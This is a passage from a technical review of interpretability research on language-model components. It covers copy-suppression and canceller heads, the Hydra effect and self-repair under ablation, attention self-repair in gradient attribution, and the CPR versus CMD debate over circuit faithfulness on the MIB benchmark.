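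Oskin's accounting also covers only direct effects on the output, so the search could not have found the S-inhibition heads' effect on attention, or features for known names that inhibit a default refusal. This limit does not explain why the search missed head 10.7, which acts mostly directly.

Some prompts may also require more suppression than ordinary text does. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) studied prompts that negate an answer. When the negated answer was "Europe", for example, attention in the middle layers suppressed related tokens such as "european". The researchers detected such suppression in over 30% of examples, but found that building a representation of the negated meaning was more common and more central. This agrees with Oskin's finding that support mostly determines which answer the model chooses, and is compatible with some targeted opposition.

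The measurements are therefore compatible. A few heads can do useful work by opposing confident predictions even if most of the opposition comes from small contributions spread over thousands of components. The disagreement is over how far to generalise. Copy suppression does not show that the rest of the opposition is useful, and Oskin's results do not rule out a suppressive role for whole heads. A better test would remove whole heads and compare pairs in which the losing token occurs earlier in the text with pairs in which an equally likely losing token does not.

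### Which components resemble a suppressor variable

In an analogy with regression, the outcome is whether a given token comes next, and the predictors are the activities of the model's components. A classical suppressor's activity would be unrelated to the outcome, and it would help only by cancelling an irrelevant part of another component's output.

In Janiak and colleagues' four-layer model, the heads that erased an earlier head's output come closest to true suppressors. The earlier head's output hardly depended on the prompt, so it carried little information about the correct answer. The later heads subtracted most of it, much as $x_2$ removes the disturbance from $x_1$. They fully match a true suppressor only if predictions get worse without the erasure, because removing a true suppressor always increases the error.

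Head 10.7 is different because its activity is related to the outcome. It responds to tokens that the model already considers likely, and those come next more often than other tokens do. The suppression neurons are also more active when their tokens come next. Positive association with the outcome and a negative effect on the prediction is the pattern of net suppression. For example, suppose that a prediction neuron and a suppression neuron correlate with the appearance of a year at 0.6 and 0.4, and with each other at 0.8. The best weights are then

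$$\beta_1 = \frac{0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 0.78, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{0.4 - 0.6 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx -0.22 .$$

Including the suppression neuron raises $R^2$ from 0.36 to about 0.38. The neuron is informative by itself, so the statistical association property would allow it some credit. But its negative weight does not mean that its activity makes a year less likely.

Head 10.7 improves on weaker copying heads only if it suppresses copied predictions more strongly where copying is more likely to be wrong. If it always removed the same fraction of every copied prediction, it would add no information, and the model could achieve the same result as easily with weaker copying heads. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts, so whether it meets this condition remains open.

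| Component | Activity related to the outcome? | Closest case in regression |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that erase an earlier head's output | Apparently little | Classical suppressor, if removal increases the error |
| Head 10.7 | Yes, positively | Net suppressor, if it does more than shrink copied predictions |
| Suppression neurons | Yes, positively | Net suppressor, if removal increases the error |
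| Feature for being unable to answer | Yes, negatively | Ordinary predictor with a negative weight |
| Component with a constant negative output | No, because it never varies | Part of the intercept |

When the outcome is an answer, the feature for declining is an ordinary negative predictor, like the protective drug that reduces damage from a toxin. It lowers the chance of an answer, and its activity predicts that no answer will follow. Constant outputs cannot be suppression in the regression sense, because something that never varies cannot cancel an error that does. This rules out most of the opposition in Oskin's main model. More of the opposing mass in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 could be suppression, because less of it is constant.

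## Whether opposing components can hide one another

If one component raises an answer's score and another lowers it by the same amount, removing both leaves the score unchanged. Removing them one at a time should reveal two large effects if the other components behave as before, but they often change in response. A component that was opposing the removed one may stop doing so, or another may take over its function, so an important component can look useless even when it is removed alone.

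### Writers and cancellers

In Wang's experiments on writers and cancellers, the two groups act almost independently, so the results are fairly easy to interpret. Each prompt contains four labelled pairs of numbers from 0 to 7 and a fifth pair for the model to label A or B according to a hidden rule. In the hierarchical family, the label might depend on whether the numbers add up to more than 7, or whether they are equal. In the modular family, it depends on whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang tested both families on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

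Wang first shortlisted heads by direct logit attribution, then assigned roles with an intervention on pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair ended with the same numbers but followed different rules. Wang gave the second prompt one head's direct contribution from the first, and measured how far the readout $R$ moved towards its value on the first prompt:

$$d_h = \text{average of } \frac{R_{\text{intervention}} - R_{\text{second}}}{R_{\text{first}} - R_{\text{second}}} .$$

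If the readout is 1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, and the intervention raises the second readout to −0.6, the head scores 0.2. Heads that passed a significance test were classified as writers if they scored at least 0.05 and as cancellers if they scored −0.05 or less. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it had a role in both families.

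Wang then kept the roles fixed and set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts per combination. Wang measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one.

| Rules and model | Change without writers | Change without cancellers | Change without both | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
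| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In every row, the effect of removing both groups is within 0.09 of the sum of the separate effects. This counts against the explanation that the cancellers work by erasing what the writers wrote. If they did, they would have nothing to erase once the writers were gone, so removing both groups would have the same effect as removing the writers alone. In the first row, the effect is 0.00 for removing both groups and −0.25 for removing the writers alone.

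Only the first row shows nearly complete cancellation, and that result depends on the type of ablation. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, removing both groups from that model lowered the readout by 0.17.

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but the models were not necessarily following the rules better. If every pair of numbers and every rule were equally likely, a model that always gave the more common label would be right on about 61% of the hierarchical questions and 71% of the modular ones. Removing heads could therefore raise accuracy by pushing a model towards that label. Some of the other results would fit this explanation. For example, replacing the *writers* with their averages raised accuracy on the modular rules by 4.0 to 8.8 points, even though it lowered the average readout. The role assignments are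 less vulnerable to this problem because the prompts in each pair end with the same question.

For the hierarchical rules, Wang's lists of the 20 heads with the largest absolute effects included 64% of the cancellers and 4% of the writers. For the modular rules, they included 59% of the writers and 8% of the cancellers. Heads that had not qualified as writers or cancellers filled 93 of the 120 places on the lists.

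The group of cancellers that supported correct antonym answers came from the hierarchical task in the 410M model. The same group still opposed the correct answer when the model had to name a country's capital. These tests also changed the readout from a difference between two labels to the logit of one word, so it is unclear whether the new task or the new readout reversed the group's role on antonyms. The rule-following tasks are artificial, and all three models are small and belong to one family.

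A similar pattern appears in models that process both images and text. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) tested five such models on 500 held-out examples each. Removing heads that promoted hallucination reduced it, and removing heads that suppressed it increased it. Removing equal numbers of both gave a hallucination rate between those two results, often close to or above the original. Removing random heads made little difference, so an auditor who tested only the combined group could easily have mistaken it for a random one.

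### When one component erases another

Cancellation has different consequences if one component's output causes the other's. To measure how much of an early head's output six later heads erase in their four-layer model, Janiak and colleagues used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which gives the share of vector $b$ that is present in vector $a$. With $b$ as the early head's output and $a$ as the residual stream, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell nearly to zero. For the combined output of the six later heads, the median ratio was −0.907, a removal of 90.7%. In a quarter of cases it was below −1.128, so they removed more than was there.

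Direct logit attribution ignores everything between a component and the output, so it counts both the early head's contribution and the later heads' opposing ones. If the early head contributes +3 to the readout by this measure, the six later heads contribute about −2.72, leaving only 0.28. A chart would show one large positive contribution and several negative ones. Their sum would be correct, but removing the early head would lower the readout by only about 0.28, because the later heads would have nothing to erase.

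On samples of the model's training text, the two sides' contributions had a correlation of −0.70. Unrelated text did not change the early head's apparent support for the answer, but greatly changed the contributions of the four other heads with the largest apparent effects. This test can therefore distinguish a head that uses the prompt from one whose contribution is an artefact of erasure.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker form of erasure in much larger models. They compared the directions of consecutive layers' outputs on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the later one removes about a fifth of the earlier one. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, although GPT-2 contains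 individual heads that suppress earlier predictions.

When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the opposition is at least partly a response to that output. The next layer usually either completely reversed each of the strongest directions in the output or boosted it by about half. The modest average therefore combines removing some content with reinforcing other content. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this directly.

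### The Hydra effect

Removing a component measures its total effect, which includes both its direct effect and any changes in later layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared total and direct effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They removed one layer's output at a time by replacing it with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's most likely answer.

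For most layers and prompts, removing a layer's output did less damage than its direct effect suggested, even though removal also deprives later layers of information. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late feed-forward layers also contributed to the recovery, because they lowered the likely answer's logit less after the removal than before.

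McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a small model in which the output is $y = x + f$. The input is $u$, and $x$ equals $u$ unless someone removes it by setting it to zero. The term $f$ can respond in either of these ways:

$$f = -x \quad\text{(erasure)}, \qquad\qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad\text{(backup)}.$$

Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases. Under erasure, $y$ is zero throughout, so $x$ never affects it. Under backup, $y$ equals $u$ before and after the removal, but it depends on $x$ before and on $f$ afterwards.

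In the real model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. The response was strongly related to the size of the removed layer's direct effect, with a straight-line fit explaining 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from weaker erasure, but attention contributed more when earlier layers were removed. The researchers who first saw backup behaviour on the Mary-and-John task suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause.

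Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, especially for heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear correlation between that effect and the result of removal.

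Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation alone. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the scale that normalisation divides by falls from $S$ to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If no later component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE} .$$

Suppose that the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51, or −0.31, a smaller drop than the 0.5 it contributed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. Setting a head's output to zero can make the problem worse. For one head in Pythia-160M, this reduced the scale on every token they examined, while substituting the head's output on other text reduced it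 on 91% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda also traced the weaker erasure to individual neurons. If an early component contributes $x$ and a later one responds with $-0.7x$, their net contribution is $0.3x$. Removing the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The responsible neurons varied between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of last-layer neurons also change by small amounts that largely cancel, so a measurement of self-repair can also hide opposing changes.

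Self-repair therefore makes it harder to measure how much a component contributes, and it is one reason Oskin's removals lowered the logit by only about half the predicted amount. Rushing and Nanda consider it less serious for circuit discovery, which only requires deciding whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important one can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

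### Nothing left to suppress

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppressing head, provides an example of weaker erasure. If a researcher removes the name mover heads on the Mary-and-John task, the model no longer strongly predicts "Mary", so head 10.7 has little to suppress. Suppose the name movers contribute +3 and the suppressing heads −1. Removing the name movers removes both contributions, so the readout falls by 2.

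McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and measured how much each later component's contribution rose. If component $c$ contributes $x_c$ before the removal and $y_c$ after it, its share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)} .$$

Head 10.7 and its companion, head 11.10, accounted for 39%. Much of the rest came from backup heads. Unlike these two heads, backup heads raise the scores of the names they attend to, but they attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. They attend to it more when the name movers are removed, so a backup head can have almost no effect on the intact model's answer but a substantial effect after the removal.

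McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain what triggers these responses. They edited the name movers' output so that later heads no longer received the part in the direction of the correct name. The contributions of most backup heads hardly changed, so those heads must respond to something else in that output.

Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. When head 10.7 suppresses a token, the model predicts it less strongly, so head 11.10 suppresses it less. If a researcher removes head 10.7, head 11.10 suppresses the token more. This interaction accounts for up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss. Testing each head separately can therefore underestimate how much the two suppress together.

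Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of response contributes, again on the Mary-and-John task. Their accounting splits the fall in the readout, $H$, as follows:

$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net response of all the other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. When ten heads that retrieve the correct name in GPT-2 XL were removed, the network made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

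The balance depends strongly on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. In the model with 410 million parameters, the response added about 0.55 logits, so the readout ended slightly higher than before. In the model with 12 billion parameters, the readout fell by about 0.38. One reason is that the smaller model had more suppression to release, since its copy-suppressing heads normally lowered the readout by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model. A removal test on this task would therefore make the retrieval heads look useless in the small model and important in the large one, even though their direct contributions were equal.

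The same masking occurs when a component is damaged but still working. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest model to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the readout fell by only 0.54.

### Whether one rule explains self-repair

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single simple explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. They say the components that appear to compensate respond in proportion to a signal, and already do so in the intact model. On this view, removing a component reveals an existing relationship rather than activating a backup mechanism.

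They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activity gradually, using a scale on which $\lambda = 1$ is the normal value, −1 is the value on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the verdict and fitted the line

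$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how the part responds to the signal, and "own" is the part's contribution when the signal is absent. Ahmad and colleagues call a part a counterweight when its $\gamma$ is negative, because it contributes more to the verdict as the signal weakens.

The scale shows why different kinds of ablation can give different results. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing the activity with the midpoint, 2, removes the information about truth. Replacing it with 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, which goes beyond its value on the false statement. Setting a component to zero can therefore add a misleading signal rather than just remove the original one.

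Of the 81 parts that the altered neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two intermediate values, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect in GPT-2 Small followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

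This is good evidence against the idea that such components switch on only when something is missing. However, it covers only components that the researchers chose because their output weights involved words for truth or falsehood. The lines also describe averages over many prompts, so they do not show that the response to a single prompt is predictable. Rushing and Nanda found the most noise at the level of single prompts. Outside the range from −1 to 1, the response levelled off.

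A counterweight does not have to lower the answer's score in the intact model. If "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −1, the part contributes 0 at $\lambda = 1$ and 1 at $\lambda = 0$. Direct attribution would assign it zero in the intact model, because its support for the answer and its opposition to the signal cancel within a single output. A backup head could work this way, so the proposed rule is compatible with McDougall and colleagues' distinction between backup and suppressing heads.

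### Attention that moves elsewhere

Self-repair can also happen inside a single attention head. A head computes a score for each earlier position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values at those positions. If someone blocks one position, the others automatically receive more weight.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with weights [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values [1, 1, 0], so the output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Blocking the first position changes the weights to [0, 1, 0], and the output is still 1. Blocking only the second position also leaves the output at 1. Blocking both leaves only the third position, and the output falls to 0.

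Gradients miss the effect too. Let $s_j$ be the weight at position $j$, $a_j$ its score before softmax, and $g_j$ the slope of the model's output $z$ with respect to $s_j$. The slope with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k) .$$

In the example, $z$ is the head's output, so the slopes $g$ equal the values [1, 1, 0]. For the first position,

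$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_1} = 0.5\,\big[\,0.5\,(1 - 1) + 0\,(1 - 0)\,\big] = 0 .$$

Raising the first position's attention score increases its weight and reduces the second position's weight by the same amount. Because the two positions have equal values, these changes cancel in the output. A gradient method therefore assigns no credit to anything in the network that affects the output only through this score, even if the head relies heavily on the two positions together.

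The weights in a real model are never exactly zero, so the gradient is small but not zero. With weights [0.49, 0.49, 0.02], it is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01. Edin and colleagues' correction flattens the weights when it computes the gradient, which gives more influence to positions with different values. At the setting they used, the weights would become about [0.45, 0.45, 0.09], and the product would rise to about 0.04. In tests on Llama-3.2 1B, the corrected gradient matched the effect of blocking the two highest-scoring positions together more closely than the ordinary gradient did.

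They found attention self-repair in every input they examined, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and data. These counts also depend on the thresholds they set for when a weight is important and when slopes are similar. Blocking the two highest-scoring positions together consistently had more effect than the sum of the effects of blocking each one separately.

Edin and colleagues compare the problem to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner, when either shot alone would be fatal. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner, so testing them separately would make both look innocent. But if a change to the prompt would affect only one of the two positions, the effect of blocking both exaggerates that position's importance.

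### What each measurement can show

The table compares four simple cases in which component A comes before component B. The numbers are either direct contributions to the readout or changes in the readout after a component is removed.

| Relationship | Direct attribution, A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B opposes the answer independently of A | +3 and −3 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
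| B erases what A wrote | +3 and −3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| B takes over if A is missing | +3 and 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Neither affects the readout | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direct attribution reveals opposition that removing both components would hide, but it cannot show whether the components act independently or one erases the other's contribution. It also misses a backup component, which contributes nothing while the model is intact. Removing A alone has a measurable effect if the opposition is independent, but none if A's contribution was being erased, if a backup replaces it, or if A does nothing. Removing both components reveals the backup, but it has no measured effect under independent opposition or erasure, so neither can be distinguished from a pair of irrelevant components.

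Real components often combine these relationships. Head 10.7 partly erases the name movers' contribution, backup heads can replace that contribution if it is lost, and normalisation rescales whatever remains. Removing components in combination can show how the readout depends on them, but explaining why requires tracing how each component's contribution changes, as Gupta and colleagues did.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and many more groups of three or more. Wang avoided testing every combination by assigning a sign to each head on one set of prompts and testing the resulting groups on another. This method works when the heads' effects are nearly additive, but it could miss backup heads, which may show no effect until another component is removed.

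Even a test that removes a single head can fail because of how it is coded. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a common implementation zeroes part of an attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together, which removes a little of every head instead of all of one. The study also recommends using a continuous measure that is not already near its maximum or minimum, and comparing the chosen heads with random heads and heads from the same layer on data not used to choose them. With these precautions, five heads had larger effects than the controls, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was not robust.

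## Whether ignoring sign gives worse circuits

Testing a circuit means keeping only the chosen edges intact, rather than removing components to see what the model loses without them. Researchers usually choose the highest-ranked edges, so they have to decide whether to rank a strongly negative edge at the top or the bottom. MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms, ranks edges both ways and uses a different score for each.

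### Two scores from one curve

Mueller and colleagues built MIB around four tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has an altered version with a different correct answer. The model runs on the original prompt, but edges outside the circuit take their values from the altered one. The readout is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus that of the altered prompt's answer. As before, faithfulness $f$ is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

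A single circuit depends on where the researcher stops adding edges. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute two areas from the resulting curve. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the areas are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and there is no upper limit. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

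Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score when they compute CPR and by absolute score when they compute CMD. They introduced these two metrics because earlier studies had used faithfulness for two different aims, and sometimes mixed them. CPR is suited to finding the parts of a model that promote a behaviour, and CMD to describing everything the model does to produce it. Hanna and colleagues also rank by absolute score because they have the second aim.

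### Adding one negative edge

The same kind of edge can improve a circuit or make it worse, as two small examples show. In both, the effects of edges are additive and the empty circuit has a readout of 0.

In the first model, three edges have effects of +7, +5 and −2, so the full readout is 10. A circuit with only the two positive edges has a readout of 12 and a faithfulness of 1.2. Adding the negative edge lowers the faithfulness to 1, which reduces CPR but makes the circuit's readout match the full model's.

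In the second model, four edges have effects of +10, −4, +3 and +1, and the full readout is again 10. The first edge alone has a faithfulness of 1. Adding the −4 edge lowers this to 0.6, because the circuit then includes the only negative effect but leaves out the +3 and +1 edges that offset it in the full model.

| Edges kept in the second model | Faithfulness, signed ranking | Distance from 1 | Faithfulness, absolute ranking | Distance from 1 |
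|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The absolute ranking gives a worse circuit at two edges and a better one at three. The two-edge circuit closest to the full model is +10 with +1, at 1.1, and neither ranking selects it. CMD depends on whether support and opposition are in the right balance at each circuit size, and a weak edge can sometimes improve that balance more than a strong one. Mueller and colleagues' description of CMD as favouring methods that find components with any strong effect is therefore only roughly true.

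### What the published scores imply

MIB's tables do not include the CMD of circuits ranked by signed score, so they don't compare the two rankings directly. But the definitions set a limit. The area between the curve and 1 cannot be smaller than the difference between the area under the curve and 1, so for any one set of circuits

$$\text{CMD} \ge |1 - \text{CPR}| .$$

The table shows this applied to EAP-IG, which had the best average results in MIB's original comparison. EAP-IG is a form of attribution patching that averages the slope over several steps between the altered prompt and the original.

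| Task and model | CPR, signed ranking | Lowest possible CMD of those circuits | CMD, absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | 1.85 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Gemma-2 | 3.20 | 2.20 | 0.04 |
| Object colours, Qwen-2.5 | 1.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 | 1.53 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Hard science, Llama-3.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

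In seven of MIB's eleven combinations of task and model, the signed circuits must be clearly further from the full model than the absolute ones. In the first two rows, they are further from it than random circuits, which have a CMD of about 0.7. On arithmetic, the two are nearly tied. The limit doesn't show which is closer in the remaining three cases, all multiple-choice tasks with Llama-3.1, because a curve that is too high at some circuit sizes and too low at others can still have an area close to 1.

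The absolute circuits for GPT-2 have a CMD of 0.03, so their CPR must be between 0.97 and 1.03, far below the 1.85 that signed ranking achieves. Ignoring sign therefore gives circuits that are much better at reproducing the model but much worse at maximizing the preference for the right answer.

Uniform gradient sampling, which learns which edges to keep so as to preserve the model's predictions, shows the same conflict. On the Mary-and-John task, its CMD is 0.03 in both GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, about as good as the best methods, but its CPR is only 0.97 in GPT-2 and 0.98 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues consider this unsurprising because the method does not select for edges that only help.

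### The objection to CMD

Edin and colleagues, whose corrected gradient allows for self-repair in attention, call CMD flawed. They argue that it penalizes methods for correctly identifying strong negative components, because including those components in the circuit lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. They also point out that taking absolute values discards the sign a method assigns to each component. Reversing the sign of every score would leave the circuits used for CMD unchanged.

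The first point is correct only for some circuits. In the second model above, adding the negative edge to a one-edge circuit increases the distance from 1, but in the first model, adding it reduces that distance to zero. The second point is correct, so CMD cannot test whether a method distinguishes support from opposition.

Edin and colleagues' results do not settle whether ignoring sign gives worse circuits. Their method has an average CPR of 2.13, well ahead of 1.56 for EAP-IG, but the two methods tie on CMD at 0.07. They suggest that their method may be better at distinguishing positive from negative edges, which only CPR would reveal. Their method does better on CMD for object colours with Gemma-2 (0.03 against 0.06) and for hard science questions (0.17 against 0.22), but worse for object colours with Llama-3.1 (0.21 against 0.14). If finding negative edges always raised CMD, it should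 do worse in every case. Nobody has measured how many truly negative edges either method finds, so these differences could have other causes.

CPR has the opposite weakness. Circuits with an average faithfulness of 3.54, which Edin and colleagues report for Gemma-2 on the Mary-and-John task, favor the right name far more strongly than the model does. Such circuits are useful for finding the parts that promote the answer, but they describe the model poorly. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which introduces a method that learns its scores by training, also reports its main MIB results as average CPR. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a competing method, most of Matryoshka attribution's lead in CPR comes from overshoot, meaning circuits with a faithfulness above 1. On that paper's own tasks, Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR of the methods compared and the worst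 CMD.

Mueller and colleagues' position that both scores are valid for different aims fits this evidence better than a preference for either score. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from a public competition on MIB in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. No entry clearly won, because the best method depended on the score.

### Reserving places for positive edges

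One entry to that competition, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the two rankings. Its team, from the Technion, argued that ranking by absolute score can select too many negative edges. For a circuit allowed $k$ edges and a quota of $q$, they first take the $qk$ edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the remaining places by absolute score.

Suppose six edges have scores of −9, −8, +7, −6, +5 and +4, and the circuit has room for four. Ranking by absolute value selects −9, −8, +7 and −6. If at least half the places must go to positive edges, +7 and +5 fill the first two, and −9 and −8 fill the rest. This quota is a minimum, so it changes nothing if the absolute ranking already includes enough positive edges.

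The team also tried to remove edges with unstable signs, which they had found in both GPT-2 (9.1% of edges) and Qwen-2.5 (6.5%). To filter such edges, they drew ten new data sets from the original prompts with replacement, scored every edge on each, and kept an edge if the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lay entirely on one side of a threshold. Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's ten scores.

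This filter is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation of the scores across data sets redrawn in this way already estimates the uncertainty, so dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow. With a threshold near zero, an edge with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2 would pass, although about one in five redrawn data sets would give it a negative score.

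The table shows CMD on the validation sets, which the team used to tune its methods.

| Task and model | Absolute ranking | With positive quota | With sign filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | 0.0411 | 0.0221 | 0.0965 |
| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0254 | 0.0217 | 0.2849 |
| Mary and John, Gemma-2 | 0.0564 | 0.0606 | 0.0350 |
| Object colours, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1403 | 0.1484 | 0.3260 |
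| Object colours, Gemma-2 | 0.1234 | 0.1058 | 0.0906 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 | 0.0417 | 0.0548 | 0.0489 |

The quota nearly halved CMD for GPT-2, but it helped in only three of the six settings. The sign filter raised CPR in all six but made CMD worse in four, and much worse in both Qwen settings. Edges with an uncertain sign may therefore matter as a group even if no single one has a reliable effect. Alternatively, the filter may have left too few edges to build the larger circuits.

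The best quota also varied. A further test combined the quota with integer linear programming, which searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. Raising the quota from 55% to 60% lowered CMD for GPT-2 and for Qwen-2.5 on both tasks. For Gemma-2, it raised CMD on two tasks and left it unchanged on the third.

The team reported test-set results for the quota only in this combination. CMD fell in four of the six settings, by at most 0.0026, and rose in the other two, by 0.0027 and 0.0102. The gains are too small to show that the quota works in general, and the largest was on object colours, where the test set has only 50 questions. The search found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the usual step-by-step procedure did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. The team takes this as a sign that the edge scores do not match the edges' true importance.

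Arad and colleagues suggest that mixing positive and high-magnitude edges, and removing inconsistent ones, may make a circuit behave more like the whole model. The validation results support this for some settings only. In the competition's table, the full combination of quota, filter and search has a CMD of 0.45 on object colours with Llama-3.1, against 0.14 for EAP-IG. (The figures for the older methods in that table match MIB's public test set, although the caption describes a private one, so small differences between rows mean little.)

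### Taking the absolute value of the whole response

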